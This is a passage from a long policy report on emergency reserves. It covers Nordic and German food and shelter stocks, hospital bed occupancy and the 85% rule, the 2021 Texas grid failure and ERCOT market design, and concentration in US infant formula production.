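Sweden lost most of the time in deciding what to do rather than in buying goods. The United States, by comparison, refilled its mask stockpile in about two years once the pandemic had begun and it had emergency money, and grain is much easier to buy than masks were in 2020. The Swedish government appointed an inquiry into food supply in 2022, received its report in January 2024, and sent a bill for legal review two years later. Meanwhile it had to work out again which agency was responsible, who would own the grain, and what European law allowed. The officials who once knew these things had retired or moved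 on. The Commission has also raised its demands on civil defence several times since 2015.

The cuts look better financially, at least for food. Asplund and Furu estimate that the SEK 200 million saved each year is worth about SEK 300 million in 2023 money. Over the 24 years from 2002 to 2025, that comes to roughly SEK 7 billion, on top of the money from the sales. The old stock would cost about SEK 2.2 billion to buy today, and the government has budgeted SEK 1.8 billion for new emergency food stocks from 2026 to 2028. Sweden could therefore replace the old stock and still be several billion kronor ahead. Svensson similarly does not count the price of new goods as a loss from the change of course, since any stockpile needs goods. He weighs the savings against the lost knowledge and the years of exposure.

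That calculation leaves out the risk. Russia became more dangerous in 2014, and Sweden had no food reserves for at least the next decade. If a war had cut off its trade in 2022, it would have had no time to spend the savings on new reserves. Money saved in quiet years can pay for a reserve later only if the country has enough warning, and Sweden's experience suggests that this means about ten years. The Defence Commission has drawn the same lesson and now wants Sweden to keep up its defences through long periods when the world looks safe.

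### Norway and Germany

Norway followed a similar course, with less to rebuild. It built grain stores around the country in the 1950s and closed them in 2003, when officials judged a serious supply failure unlikely. In 2024 the government signed contracts with private companies to store 30,000 tonnes of grain, and it aims for 82,500 tonnes by the end of the decade, enough for about three months. As in Sweden, the state owns the grain and the companies store it in their existing buildings. Norway also stopped requiring shelters in new buildings in 1998, and in January 2025 the government announced that it would bring the requirement back for large ones. This would add shelters only as fast as developers put up large buildings, and Norway's existing shelters have room for less than half the population.

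After the Cold War, Germany kept its emergency food reserves but stopped maintaining its public shelters. The federal government still stores roughly 800,000 tonnes of grain, rice, pulses and condensed milk at about 150 secret sites, or nine to ten kilograms per resident. Grain is easy to keep because the state can sell old stock to millers or feed producers and buy new, but there is no such market for old bunkers. In 2007 the federal and state governments agreed to stop maintaining public shelters. When they halted the closures in 2022, 579 were left, with places for about 480,000 people in a country of 84 million. Ralph Tiesler, head of the federal civil protection office, said in 2025 that Germany could not build enough new bunkers in time. He proposed adapting tunnels, underground stations and car parks to shelter a million people, and estimated that civil protection as a whole would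 need at least €10 billion over four years.

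## How did hospitals come to have so few empty beds?

A hospital's reserve for an emergency is mostly the ordinary beds that are empty that day and the staff to look after patients in them. Hospitals draw on this reserve every week because patients do not arrive at an even rate, whereas a grain store can stay untouched for years. English hospitals now fill more than nine beds in ten. Germany has three times as many beds per head as the United Kingdom, and German health experts have debated for years whether to close more than half of the country's hospitals.

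### Why a hospital needs empty beds

Suppose an average of four patients a day need a place on a ward, and they stay an average of five days. They will need 20 beds on average. If they came at fixed hours and all stayed exactly five days, 20 beds would be enough. Real arrivals and stays vary, so the ward might need 14 beds one week and 27 the next. With only 20 beds, the queue would keep growing, because the ward can't save empty beds from a quiet week for a busy one.

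Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how many extra beds the ward needs. The table assumes that patients arrive at random, that their stays vary widely and that they wait if the ward is full. The average wait is the chance that the ward is full, times the average stay, divided by the number of beds above 20. With 25 beds, that is 0.21 × 5 days ÷ 5, or 0.21 days.

| Beds | Average occupancy | Chance of finding the ward full | Average wait |
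|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67% | 2% | 18 minutes |
| 27 | 74% | 10% | under 2 hours |
| 25 | 80% | 21% | 5 hours |
| 23 | 87% | 42% | 17 hours |
| 22 | 91% | 57% | 34 hours |
| 21 | 95% | 76% | nearly 4 days |

Cutting the ward from 30 beds to 27 adds little more than an hour to the average wait, but cutting it from 22 to 21 adds more than two days. A manager who removes beds a few at a time will therefore see almost no harm at first, and may conclude that the beds were unnecessary.

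A children's ward in Greater Manchester had 34 beds and filled 54% of them on average, which looks wasteful. Proudlove (2024), in *The 85% bed occupancy fallacy*, calculated that cutting the ward to 22 beds would raise occupancy to 85%, but would also raise the chance of every bed being full from 0.1% to 34%. He argues that hospitals should first decide how often they can accept running out of beds, and let the occupancy rate follow from that.

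Large groups of beds can safely run fuller than small ones, because one patient's late discharge matters less among 200 beds than among 20. *A New Approach for Understanding International Hospital Bed Numbers* (Jones, 2024) estimates that a 200-bed group turns away 0.1% of patients when it is 83% full, 1% at 90% and 3% at 93%. The Manchester ward could keep its risk at 0.1% only by staying about 56% full. Most hospitals divide their beds into several groups, since a child cannot take a maternity bed. In *Addressing overestimation and insensitivity in the 85% target for average bed occupancy*, Pratt and Wood (2021) simulated wards using records of how long patients stay in English hospitals. In their simulation, a 25-bed gynaecology ward had to be only 57–58% full on average to limit running out of beds to 2% of days.

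These models treat each patient's arrival as unrelated to the next, which is untrue in a flu outbreak. Jones finds that demand for hospital care varies two to three times as much as random arrivals would explain. An epidemic also fills neighbouring hospitals at the same time, so they cannot take each other's patients. Backup machines have the same weakness when a single cause disables several at once, which is known as common-cause failure.

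### Where the 85% rule came from

British planners often apply the same 85% limit on bed occupancy to every hospital. In *Time to stop talking about bed occupancy*, Findlay (2019) traced the citations that medical colleges and government auditors gave for this limit to a single computer simulation, which Bagust and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 1999.

The simulation represented an imaginary English hospital with 200 beds for emergency patients. According to *Chapter 39 Bed occupancy* (2017), a draft guideline from NICE, which advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on treatment, Bagust and colleagues ran eleven experiments over 1,000 simulated days. They counted the days on which at least one patient who needed a bed immediately could not get one. There were almost no such days below 85% average occupancy, but they made up about 1% of days at 90% and 19% at 100%.

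Bagust and colleagues concluded from a simulation that risks become discernible when bed occupancy exceeds about 85%, and that a hospital can expect regular bed shortages and periodic crises at 90% or more. The National Audit Office later gave 85% as the threshold for those shortages and crises. The simulation did not measure harm to patients or the cost of extra beds, or test whether 85% suited hospitals of other sizes. Jones also points out that it assumed only a modest rise in admissions each winter. Bagust and colleagues also concluded that spare beds are essential and that whoever buys hospital care should pay for them.

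Evidence from real hospitals that crowding harms patients is weak. NICE reviewed seven studies covering about three million admissions and rated all of their evidence very low quality. In a Danish study of 2.65 million admissions, patients in departments that were 90–99% full were 2% more likely to die in hospital than patients in departments less than 80% full. The difference rose to 9% in departments more than 110% full. An Australian study found 20% more deaths within a week when hospitals were 90–99% full than when they were below 90%. Only the Danish study adjusted for the month of admission. Hospitals are fuller and patients sicker in winter, so the Australian figure probably overstates the harm done by crowding. NICE proposed that hospitals plan to limit the risks of going above 90% occupancy, a threshold it called pragmatic.

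### Why the beds went

NHS beds per head in England fell every year from 1960 to 2020, by 78% in total (Keown, Alder and colleagues, 2025, *Long term trends in NHS inpatient bed provision in England, 1960–2020*). The steepest falls were in beds for people with learning disabilities (99%) and mental illness (91%), after governments moved their care out of long-stay institutions. Acute beds, for patients who are seriously ill or need surgery, fell by 63%.

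Better medicine explains much of the fall in bed numbers. Surgeons now send many patients home on the day of the operation, and others recover faster than they once did. *The number of hospital beds* (2024), by the British health think tank the King's Fund, reports that England had 56% fewer overnight beds in 2023/24 than in 1987/88 and more than six times as many day beds. A hospital that halves the average stay needs only half as many beds for the same number of patients, and it can close the rest without making care less safe.

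But the cuts went further than that. A government inquiry in 2000 also listed rising occupancy among the reasons for the fall in beds, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (2000), the record of the British parliament. Occupancy was then about 84%. The Health Foundation's *REAL Centre Projections* (2021) reports that admissions rose by 15% between 2010/11 and 2018/19 while beds fell by 5%. By the end of 2023/24 occupancy had reached a record 93%.

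The way governments pay hospitals also discourages empty beds. In 1983 Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, began paying hospitals a fixed sum for each case, based on the diagnosis, instead of reimbursing their costs. England and Germany adopted similar systems in the early 2000s. Under these systems a hospital earns as much from a four-day stay as from an eight-day one, so it gains by sending patients home sooner, and it earns nothing from an empty bed.

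Jones, who has forecast demand for beds for three decades, also blames the way new English hospitals were approved. From the 1990s to 2018, private investors financed many of them under contracts that had to meet Treasury affordability tests. He says that projects could win approval only by promising large cuts in beds, and that consultants produced unrealistic forecasts of admissions to justify the cuts. Jones is a severe critic of NHS planning, but Findlay describes a similar practice. Planners began by assuming 85% occupancy, found that they could not afford enough beds, and tried 90% and then 95% until the number of beds fitted the budget.

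English hospitals with no free beds postpone planned operations. When demand rises, patients on the waiting list wait longer because there are no empty beds to absorb the increase, and this harm did not appear in the hospitals' accounts.

Germany also cut beds, from about 665,000 in 1991 to 494,000 in 2019, but occupancy fell from 84% to 77% because the average stay dropped from 14 days to about seven. Occupancy would have fallen further if hospitals had not admitted more people, 19.5 million in 2017 compared with under 15 million in 1991. Germany still had 7.66 beds per 1,000 people in 2023, according to Trading Economics' *Hospital Beds by Country*, while the United Kingdom had 2.44, according to the Ontario Health Coalition's *OECD Hospital Beds Per 1000 Population in 2023*.

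The number of hospital beds in the United States fell from almost five per 1,000 people in 1990 to fewer than three before the pandemic. Hospitals were still only about two-thirds full, partly because many are small. Occupancy has since risen to about 75%, mainly because hospitals closed beds they no longer had the staff to run.

Few rich countries have let hospital bed occupancy rise as far as England has. Occupancy averaged 72% in 2023 across the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, according to the OECD's *Hospital beds and occupancy*. Of the 29 members with comparable data, only Ireland and Canada exceeded 85%, and almost all had lower occupancy than in 2013.

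### Germany's dispute over closing hospitals

In July 2019 the Bertelsmann Foundation, a German think tank, proposed cutting the number of general hospitals from about 1,400 to fewer than 600. *Reorganizing Germany's Hospital Landscape* (Böcken, 2019) summarises its case, which rested mainly on the quality of care. A third of German hospitals had no CT scanner, and 61% could not perform a coronary angiography, an X-ray examination for finding blocked heart arteries. In 2016, 36 of 38 hospitals around Cologne treated heart attacks, but 21 of them recorded no use of the preferred emergency procedure for reopening the artery. The foundation's researchers thought 14 hospitals would be enough for the region.

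The other argument for cutting beds was staffing. Keeping one specialist on duty around the clock takes about 5.5 specialists, so small hospitals spread scarce doctors thinly. Germany had more hospital staff per resident than other countries but fewer per patient.

The German Hospital Federation called the plan to close more than half of Germany's hospitals "the destruction of social infrastructure" (*Kahlschlag in der Gesundheitsversorgung*, 2019). A patients' foundation also objected to the closures (DocCheck, *Kliniksterben*).

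The plan would have cut beds from 480,000 to 285,000 while keeping occupancy at about 80%. By its figures, the average number of patients in hospital each day would fall from about 390,000 to 230,000 in 2030, because millions would be treated without an overnight stay. The number of empty beds would therefore fall from about 90,000 to 55,000.

COVID-19 reached Germany in January 2020, six months after the proposal. The country had about 28,000 intensive-care beds, or 34 per 100,000 people. England had just over 4,000, or about seven per 100,000, though countries define these beds differently. During the first wave, in April 2020, fewer than 3,000 COVID-19 patients were in German intensive care at once, and more than 10,000 beds were free. German hospitals took in patients from Italy, France and the Netherlands. During the second wave, almost 6,000 COVID-19 patients were in intensive care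 in early January 2021, and Saxony, in the east, had to send some patients to other states.

Opponents of the closures argued that the first wave proved the supposedly excess beds had been a reserve. Supporters answered that hospitals had freed many of the beds by postponing operations, for which the government paid them €560 a day per empty bed, and that they had run short of nurses before they ran short of beds. The OECD likewise judged that staffing limited countries more than bed numbers did. That weakens the case for keeping small hospitals as a pandemic reserve, since a bed without an intensive-care nurse is little use to a patient on a ventilator. But closing 195,000 beds in Germany could still have been unsafe, because hospitals would have had fewer planned inpatient operations to postpone and so could have freed fewer beds in a surge.

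Since the pandemic, the economic institute RWI, whose researcher Boris Augurzky had been one of the foundation's experts, has continued to argue that larger hospitals would save lives and money. RWI's *Zukunftsfeste Krankenhausstrukturen* reports that the number of hospital sites fell by only about 5% between 2019 and 2023. It calculates that 99% of the population would still live within a 30-minute drive of a hospital if only about 740 of the 1,600 existing sites remained. A federal reform that took effect in January 2025 is meant to pay hospitals partly for keeping services ready, however many patients they treat, which would weaken the incentive to fill beds.

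### Occupancy and surge plans in 2025 and 2026

England's hospitals were 95.6% full in the first week of February 2026, according to the *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026) from NHS Providers, the association of NHS hospital trusts. A month later they were 95.2% full, and patients well enough to leave occupied 13,967 beds a day. Many of these patients are waiting for a place in a care home or for help at home.

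Even in June, hospitals treated an average of 2,241 emergency department patients and 669 ward patients a day in corridors and other unsuitable places, according to Healthcare Conferences UK's *Nearly 3000 NHS patients a day receiving corridor care* (2026).

England had 104,455 general and acute beds in the last quarter of 2023, according to Jones. They were 93% full on average, and England would have needed almost 10,000 more to bring that down to 85%. Discharging every patient who was fit to leave would free more beds than that, but only if councils and care homes could take those patients. The BMA, the British doctors' union, reports in its *NHS hospital beds data analysis* that the government set aside £1.5 billion of capital spending for 2025–26, partly for new beds.

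English hospitals rely on converting existing space to handle surges. Each winter they open extra "escalation" beds. Before the pandemic, the plan for intensive care was to double the number of beds by taking over operating theatres, anaesthetic rooms and parts of emergency departments. Such conversions can be quick, but they stop other treatment and need staff who are already busy. The NHS also runs "virtual wards", which monitor patients at home. They had 12,400 places in August 2024 and were 71% full on average that year, so they had more spare capacity than hospitals did.

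In November 2026 Parliament's Health and Social Care Committee asked ministers to restore the 2023/24 national limit of 92% bed occupancy, and to give it as much weight as the target for waiting times in emergency departments. *MPs call for hospital bed occupancy target* (2026) also describes a "stark" difference in tone between ministers and NHS staff about how ready hospitals were for winter.

Flu came early that year. English hospitals had 3,834 flu patients a day in the last week of November, compared with 1,717 in the same week of 2025 (Kirby and Jones, 2026, *Thousands fill hospital beds as early flu wave sweeps England*). If hospitals were as full as they had been in March, they had about 5,000 empty beds, and the extra flu patients would have needed about two-fifths of them.

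## Why did Texas run out of electricity in February 2021?

The generators on a power grid must produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment. If they fall too far behind, safety switches disconnect the remaining generators and the whole grid loses power. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, came within minutes of this on 15 February 2021. To prevent it, ERCOT ordered the largest deliberate power cut in American history. Its forecast for that winter had shown far more capacity than it needed.

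### The margin on paper

Planners measure a grid's spare capacity by its *reserve margin*, the percentage by which generating capacity exceeds expected peak demand, after subtracting the demand that customers have agreed to give up in an emergency. For the winter of 2020–21, ERCOT expected to have 82,284 megawatts (MW) of capacity. One megawatt is enough for about 200 Texas homes at peak times. ERCOT expected demand to peak at 57,699 MW, of which customers had agreed to give up 2,764 MW. That left 54,935 MW to supply, so the reserve margin was 49.8%. The reference level for ERCOT was only 13.8%, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the report of an inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards.

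A reserve margin shows how much capacity exists but not how much of it might fail at once, so ERCOT also ran harsher scenarios. In the worst of them, demand reached 67,200 MW while an extreme number of plants broke down, and ERCOT still had 1,352 MW left. Adding weak winds to that scenario would have left ERCOT 3,927 MW short, but it did not test that combination.

### How Texas pays for plants that seldom run

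A power station that runs only on the hottest and coldest days costs its owner money all year. Texas has an *energy-only market*, which pays generators for the power they sell but not for being available. So the owner must recover the whole year's costs in a few hours when power is scarce and the wholesale price jumps. A megawatt-hour (one megawatt for one hour) usually sells for a few tens of dollars, but in February 2021 the price could rise to a cap of $9,000.

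Suppose a gas plant has fixed costs of $90,000 a year for each megawatt of capacity and fuel costs of $100 per megawatt-hour. Selling at the price cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, it would cover its fixed costs for the year in just over 10 hours. Under the $3,000 cap that applied in 2011, it would have needed about 31 hours.

In theory, when there are too few plants, scarce hours become more common and investors build more, so no official has to decide how much spare capacity the state needs. But the economist Joskow (2007) argued in *Capacity Payments in Imperfect Electricity Markets* that generators in such markets earn too little to support the capacity customers would want, which economists call the "missing money" problem. One cause is the price caps that regulators impose to stop generators exploiting a shortage. Peter Cramton, an economist who later became vice chair of ERCOT's board,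 had made a related argument with Steven Stoft in 2006. Most customers neither see the hourly price nor respond to it, so the regulator sets the price in a shortage.

Even a high enough price cap might not attract investors, because shortages are irregular. A plant might earn nothing extra for nine years and then have 100 hours at the cap in the tenth. Newbery (2015) distinguishes "missing money" from "missing markets", where revenue would be adequate but investors lack the confidence to rely on it. Investors also have to trust that politicians will leave the cap alone after an expensive crisis.

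The rival design is a *capacity payment*, which plants receive for being available whether or not they run. PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, buys capacity in advance at auction. Every plant that wins gets the auction price, including those that would have stayed open without it. If Texas had paid $90,000 a year for each of its 82,284 MW, the annual bill would have been $7.4 billion, though lower prices in scarce hours would have offset some of that for customers. The cost can also change abruptly, as when PJM's capacity bill rose from $2.2 billion for 2024–25 to $14.7 billion for 2025–26.

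Economists disagree about whether the extra money is well spent. Joskow thought better pricing in scarce hours would reduce but not eliminate the missing-money problem, which leaves a role for capacity payments. Hogan (2016) would correct the prices first and add money to the energy market in the meantime. Wilson, in *Missing Money Revisited*, argues that regulators have largely fixed the original flaws. Grid Strategies' *Too Much of the Wrong Thing* (2024) objects that capacity markets define what they buy too crudely. The freeze of December 2022 supports that objection. Nearly a quarter of PJM's capacity was out of action at the worst point, and PJM had been paying for many of the plants that failed, though it avoided ordering power cuts.

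### The freeze

ERCOT's meteorologist began warning colleagues on 28 January 2021 that the middle of February could be as cold as a severe freeze ten years earlier. Temperatures later fell to −14°C in Austin and −12°C in Houston. Many Texans heat their homes with electricity, and on the evening of 14 February demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW. Power stations broke down through the night, and at 1:20 a.m. ERCOT ordered its first power cut, of 1,000 MW.

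That was too little. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current drops. It fell so low that about 17,000 MW of generators would have disconnected automatically if it had stayed there for nine minutes. It stayed there for more than four minutes before further cuts brought it back up. By seven that evening ERCOT had ordered cuts of 20,000 MW, and it kept some cuts in place for more than 70 hours. Local power companies were supposed to rotate the cuts between neighbourhoods, but had trouble doing so because the cuts were so large.

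More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, many from hypothermia, or from carbon monoxide poisoning as they tried to keep warm. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the Texas economy at $80–130 billion.

From the morning of 15 February to the early afternoon of 17 February, an average of 34,000 MW of ERCOT's expected capacity was unavailable. FERC and NERC found that freezing caused about 48% of the breakdowns and failed starts at ERCOT's plants. Many plants measure pressure through thin tubes of water called sensing lines. When the water freezes, the control system receives a false reading and shuts the plant down. In the region next to ERCOT, 15 centimetres of uninsulated, unheated tubing helped to shut down an 899 MW gas unit. Ice on turbine blades also stopped wind farms, and ERCOT's wind output averaged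 3,100 MW during the power cuts, compared with the 7,070 MW ERCOT had counted on.

Much of this equipment should have kept working. Across Texas and the neighbouring regions, 81% of the freeze-related outages happened at temperatures above the units' stated design limits. Those limits often did not account for freezing rain, snow or wind, which strips heat from pipes and boilers. Many owners in Texas did not know their plants' design temperatures.

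Gas supply failed at the same time, with Texas production falling 70% below its January average, mainly because wells froze or icy roads kept crews from reaching them. This was a common-cause failure, since the same cold front shut down some power plants and cut the fuel that the surviving plants needed. Only 29% of the gas-fired units that broke down in the region had firm contracts for both the gas and its delivery. Such contracts give a buyer priority when gas is short.

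The power cuts then made the gas shortage worse. Most of the gas facilities in the inquiry's survey were not on the lists of sites that power companies should spare, so some lost the electricity that ran their pumps and compressors. But 60% of the gas-fired generating units that would run short of fuel had already done so by 14 February, before ERCOT cut anyone off, so the cuts did not start the shortage.

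### Earlier warnings

Texas power stations had failed in the cold before 2021. In December 1989 ERCOT ordered its first system-wide rolling blackouts, and the state regulator, the Public Utility Commission, then advised plant owners to protect their equipment. The advice was voluntary, and owners gradually stopped following it. Many of the plants that failed in 1989 failed again in the freeze of February 2011, according to FERC and NERC's *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011).

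The 2011 freeze was a smaller version of the 2021 disaster. As in 2021, ERCOT began with an adequate reserve margin, and on the first day it had 3,100 MW of fast-acting reserves against a minimum of 2,300 MW. Within two days 193 generating units had failed or reduced their output, and at the worst point about a third of the fleet was unavailable. ERCOT cut off 4,000 MW of customer demand and restored power in under eight hours. Nearly half of its *black start* units, which can restart a dead grid without outside power, were out for maintenance or failed during the storm.

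In 2011, FERC and NERC advised plant owners to insulate and heat vulnerable pipes, build windbreaks, find out what temperatures their plants could withstand and train staff every winter. They wrote that in many cases the fixes "would not be unduly expensive". The FLAW's *The Blind Eye Blizzard* reports that a consultant's review for the Texas regulator repeated the criticism and recommended a way to enforce compliance. The advice remained voluntary. In 2021, more than 40% of the owners surveyed in ERCOT and the area to its east had not adopted specific recommendations from the 2011 report or from later guidance.

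From the winter of 2011–12, ERCOT staff visited 75 to 80 generating units a year to check their winter preparations, usually with the regional standards body. ERCOT also asked owners to declare each autumn that they had prepared for winter. In the cold spells that followed, frozen instruments shut down fewer plants. But the inspectors could check only whether an owner was following its own plan, and could seldom judge whether the plan was any good. About 82% of the companies that declared themselves ready for the winter of 2020–21 had at least one unit fail or lose output because of freezing.

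El Paso, at the western tip of Texas, followed the advice. Its utility, which is outside ERCOT, lost most of its local generation in 2011 and cut off 253,000 customers. It then built new units that could run in much colder weather and protected its older ones. In 2021 only about 3,000 of its customers lost power, most of them for a few minutes. El Paso could also import electricity from western states that were not freezing, so protection was not the only reason it did better.

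### Too few plants, or unprotected ones?

The simplest explanation of the blackout is that Texas had too few power stations because it paid nothing for spare ones. Another is that it had enough but had not protected them from the cold. ERCOT's figures make it possible to estimate how much each contributed.

Demand was far higher than ERCOT had forecast. FERC and NERC estimate that it would have peaked at about 76,800 MW if nobody had been cut off, about 33% above the ordinary winter forecast. That would have reduced the reserve margin from 49.8% to about 11%.

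| | MW |
|---|---|
| Capacity ERCOT counted on | 82,300 |
| Less ordinary winter breakdowns and maintenance | −8,600 |
| Less the shortfall in wind output | −4,000 |
| Plus customers who had agreed to cut their use | +2,800 |
| Capacity left to meet demand | 72,500 |
| Demand | 76,800 |
| Shortage | 4,300 |

If only an ordinary number of plants had broken down, ERCOT would still have been about 4,300 MW short in the worst hours, before allowing for the reserves it must always hold. That is about a fifth of the 20,000 MW it cut. Part of the wind shortfall was also due to ice. Lack of capacity alone might therefore have caused rolling blackouts at the peak, but not three days of cuts.

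Building more plants of the same kind would also have been expensive. ERCOT lost about 41% of its expected capacity, so it would have needed about 34,000 MW of new plants, failing at the same rate, to get another 20,000 MW of working capacity. At $90,000 per megawatt, that would have cost about $3.1 billion a year. Under the break-even rule, the new plants would be worth paying for only if they prevented an $80 billion disaster at least once every 26 years or so. Texas had blackouts from cold in 1989, 2011 and 2021, but only the last was on that scale. New gas plants would also have relied on the same failing gas supply.

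Protecting existing plants looks like a better use of money, though no single repair would have prevented the blackout. FERC (2021) says that protecting four types of component could have reduced outages in ERCOT by 67%. Freezing caused only about 48% of the outages, so that figure probably refers to outages from freezing alone. If so, the reduction would have been about a third of the 34,000 MW total, or roughly 11,000 MW. Much of the remaining reduction would have had to come from protecting the gas supply and keeping its electricity on.

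Texas can be compared with two neighbouring grids that had freezing weather at the same time, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) to the north and the southern part of the Midcontinent grid (MISO) to the east.

| Grid | Forecast reserve margin | Average capacity unavailable | Largest cut for lack of power | Duration of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 49.8% | 34,000 MW for over 2 days | 20,000 MW | over 70 hours |
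| SPP | 59.1% | 20,000 MW for over 4 days | 2,718 MW | over 4 hours |
| MISO South | 48.8% (all of MISO) | 14,500 MW for 2 days | 700 MW | over 2 hours |

Most utilities in SPP and MISO South own their power stations and recover approved costs from their customers, so paying for winter protection was less risky for them. Yet 15% of SPP's generating units had no winter plan, compared with 7% of ERCOT's. SPP and MISO South avoided a disaster mainly by importing electricity, nearly 13,000 MW at the peak, from eastern states that were not as cold. ERCOT could import only a little over 1,000 MW, because Texas has kept its grid largely separate from the rest of the country, partly to avoid federal regulation.

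The energy-only market was still partly responsible. After the regulator ordered ERCOT to hold the price at the cap, a plant that ran through the 70 hours could earn about $630,000 per megawatt, or seven years of fixed costs. This large reward had not persuaded enough owners to prepare. ERCOT cut at most 1.4 million megawatt-hours (20,000 MW for 70 hours), so even the low estimate of the economic loss comes to at least $57,000 per megawatt-hour, more than six times the price cap. Owners who compared the cost of insulation with the price of electricity therefore counted only a small part of the loss from a blackout.

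The dispute over the market began as soon as power was restored. Cramton (2021), who had resigned from ERCOT's board on 24 February, set out his account of the crisis. A group of researchers and industry experts read him as saying that the market had essentially worked, and replied in Utility Dive that it had failed in both 2011 and 2021. Cramton himself wanted reforms, and in *Fostering Resiliency with Good Market Design* he proposes better-insulated homes, customers who use less when prices rise, and a market in which companies buy electricity well ahead. Hartley, Medlock and Hung (2026) conclude in *The Texas Deep Freeze of February 2021* that no single problem explains the blackout, but that failure to spot risks in the fuel supply was a major one. They add that most of the proposed remedies did not address what had happened, and that lobbying may have driven some of them.

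### What Texas changed

The state made winter protection compulsory. A June 2021 law allowed fines of up to $1 million a day, and the Public Utility Commission adopted its first rule that October. Owners had to use "best efforts" to fix whatever had frozen the previous winter, train their staff and determine the lowest temperature at which each plant could run. A stricter rule in 2022 set a standard based on local records of wind chill, and ERCOT now inspects plants to check that they meet it. A federal standard with a similar purpose took effect in 2024. Texas also required important gas facilities to prepare for cold and to register with power companies, which can then avoid cutting off their electricity.

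Changes to the market were less consistent. The commission lowered the price cap from $9,000 to $5,000 at the start of 2022, so the plant in the earlier example now needs 18 hours of scarcity a year instead of 10. The lower cap protects customers from ruinous bills but confirms investors' fear that officials will change the rules after a crisis. In 2023 the commission backed a *performance credit mechanism*, under which electricity retailers would have paid generators for being available in the riskiest hours. This would have been close to a capacity payment, except that a frozen plant could not have earned it. Legislators limited the mechanism's net cost to $1 billion a year, and the commission shelved it in December 2024 after studies suggested that it would do little for reliability within that limit.

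Texas instead lends money for new plants through the Texas Energy Fund, which voters approved in November 2023. The fund offers 20-year loans at 3% interest for plants that can run on demand, which in practice means gas. By the end of 2025 it had signed loans for about 3,500 MW, and several other applicants had withdrawn. The loans add capacity, but a lack of capacity was the smaller problem in 2021, and the new plants depend on the gas supply that failed then. However, the plants must meet the new weather rules, and demand is growing.

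On 5 December 2025, ERCOT also began choosing the cheapest combination of electricity and short-term reserves every few minutes, a change it expects will save over $1 billion a year (ERCOT, 2026).

The grid has got through later cold spells without system-wide cuts, including those of December 2022 and January 2024. On 20 February 2025, demand averaged 80,376 MW in the peak hour, more than it would have reached in 2021 had nobody lost power. ERCOT had an actual margin of about 9.9% and kept enough reserves, according to Texas RE, which enforces the federal standards in the state. These cold spells were shorter or milder than the one in 2021, so the new rules have not yet been tested in one as long and severe.

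### Data centres and the margin in late 2026

Texas now has to plan for customers who may never arrive, because developers often apply to connect sites that they will not build. By the spring of 2026 ERCOT was tracking 410,000 MW of large sites that had applied to connect, 87% of them data centres, according to 660 AM The Answer's *ERCOT reports highlight energy demands on state grid* (2026). ERCOT's preliminary forecasts, in Reuters' *ERCOT sees surge in power demand by 2030s amid data center growth* (2026), vary greatly depending on which sites it counts. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that ERCOT has 130,000 MW of capacity available at the peak.

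| Demand counted | Peak demand | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecast for 2026 | 98,087 MW | 33% |
| Base forecast for 2032 | 111,318 MW | 17% |
| 2032, with all large and medium sites that transmission companies report | 367,790 MW | −65% |

A reserve margin used to depend mainly on how many power stations would be running, but it now depends just as much on which data centres planners expect to be built. ERCOT's early-2025 report projected a negative margin for 2027, which some observers doubted, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT’s Revised CDR Report Met with Doubts*. Henry explains in *Capacity, Demand, and Reserves Report* that a 2023 state law made ERCOT count planned sites on weaker evidence than before. In May 2026 ERCOT asked the regulator for permission to skip that month's edition of the report.

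Some of the growth in demand has already happened. DiGangi (2026), in *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs*, reports that average peak demand exceeded a 2023 record in each of six weeks from late July. Solar farms and batteries helped ERCOT meet that demand. But Cobler (2026), in *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*, reports that the grid could falter if demand doubles by 2032. The analytics firm Ascend expects more than 80% of the new large sites to lack matching generation by 2030, according to Wilden (2026), in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*.

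In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres waiting to connect to the grid. Developers who do not disclose their owners, finances and water use could lose access (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The audit covers up to 300 projects, and ERCOT aimed to finish it by December. Officials said that the pause on new connections that came with the audit could affect the next long-term forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). If the audit removes speculative projects, the projected margin would rise without any new power stations.

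Solar power and batteries help much less in a long freeze. Texas batteries typically run for only an hour or two at full power, and winter demand often peaks around dawn, when solar panels produce little. ERCOT's *MORA February 2026* (2025) rated the hour ending at 8 a.m. as the riskiest of that month. It forecast a margin of 52.8% for that hour under normal conditions, slightly more than the 49.8% ERCOT had forecast for the winter of the blackout.

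Data centres could also provide some of the reserve. A 2025 state law requires sites of 75 MW or more that connect from 2026 to let the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. Many data centres have their own generators, usually diesel, and could keep working through a short outage. In a freeze lasting several days, they would need fuel deliveries over icy roads like those that kept repair crews from the gas wells in 2021.

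## Why can one closed factory cause a national shortage?

One closed factory can cause a national shortage if it makes a large part of the supply and the other factories cannot make more. A plant, firm or system whose loss stops the whole supply is called a *single point of failure*, but losing even a fifth of the supply can be enough to cause a shortage. The United States ran short of infant formula in 2022, a cancer drug in 2023 and hospital fluids in 2024, each time after one plant stopped work.

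### How formula came to depend on a few plants

About 2.5 million American babies were drinking infant formula in 2020, and more than a million of them were under six months old and had no other food. Two companies sold most of it. In 2021, Abbott, which makes Similac, had 40% of the market and Mead Johnson, which makes Enfamil, had 31%, according to the National Academies' *Infant Formula Demand and Supply Before the 2022 Shortage* (2024).

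Large factories make infant formula more cheaply than small ones, because the driers, filling lines and safety tests cost about the same however many cans the factory makes. If a plant has fixed costs of $50 million a year, those costs add $5 to each can when the plant makes 10 million cans, and $1 when it makes 50 million. A company that buys a competitor can therefore save money by moving production into one plant and closing the other. By April 2024, five manufacturers ran about a dozen formula plants in the country.

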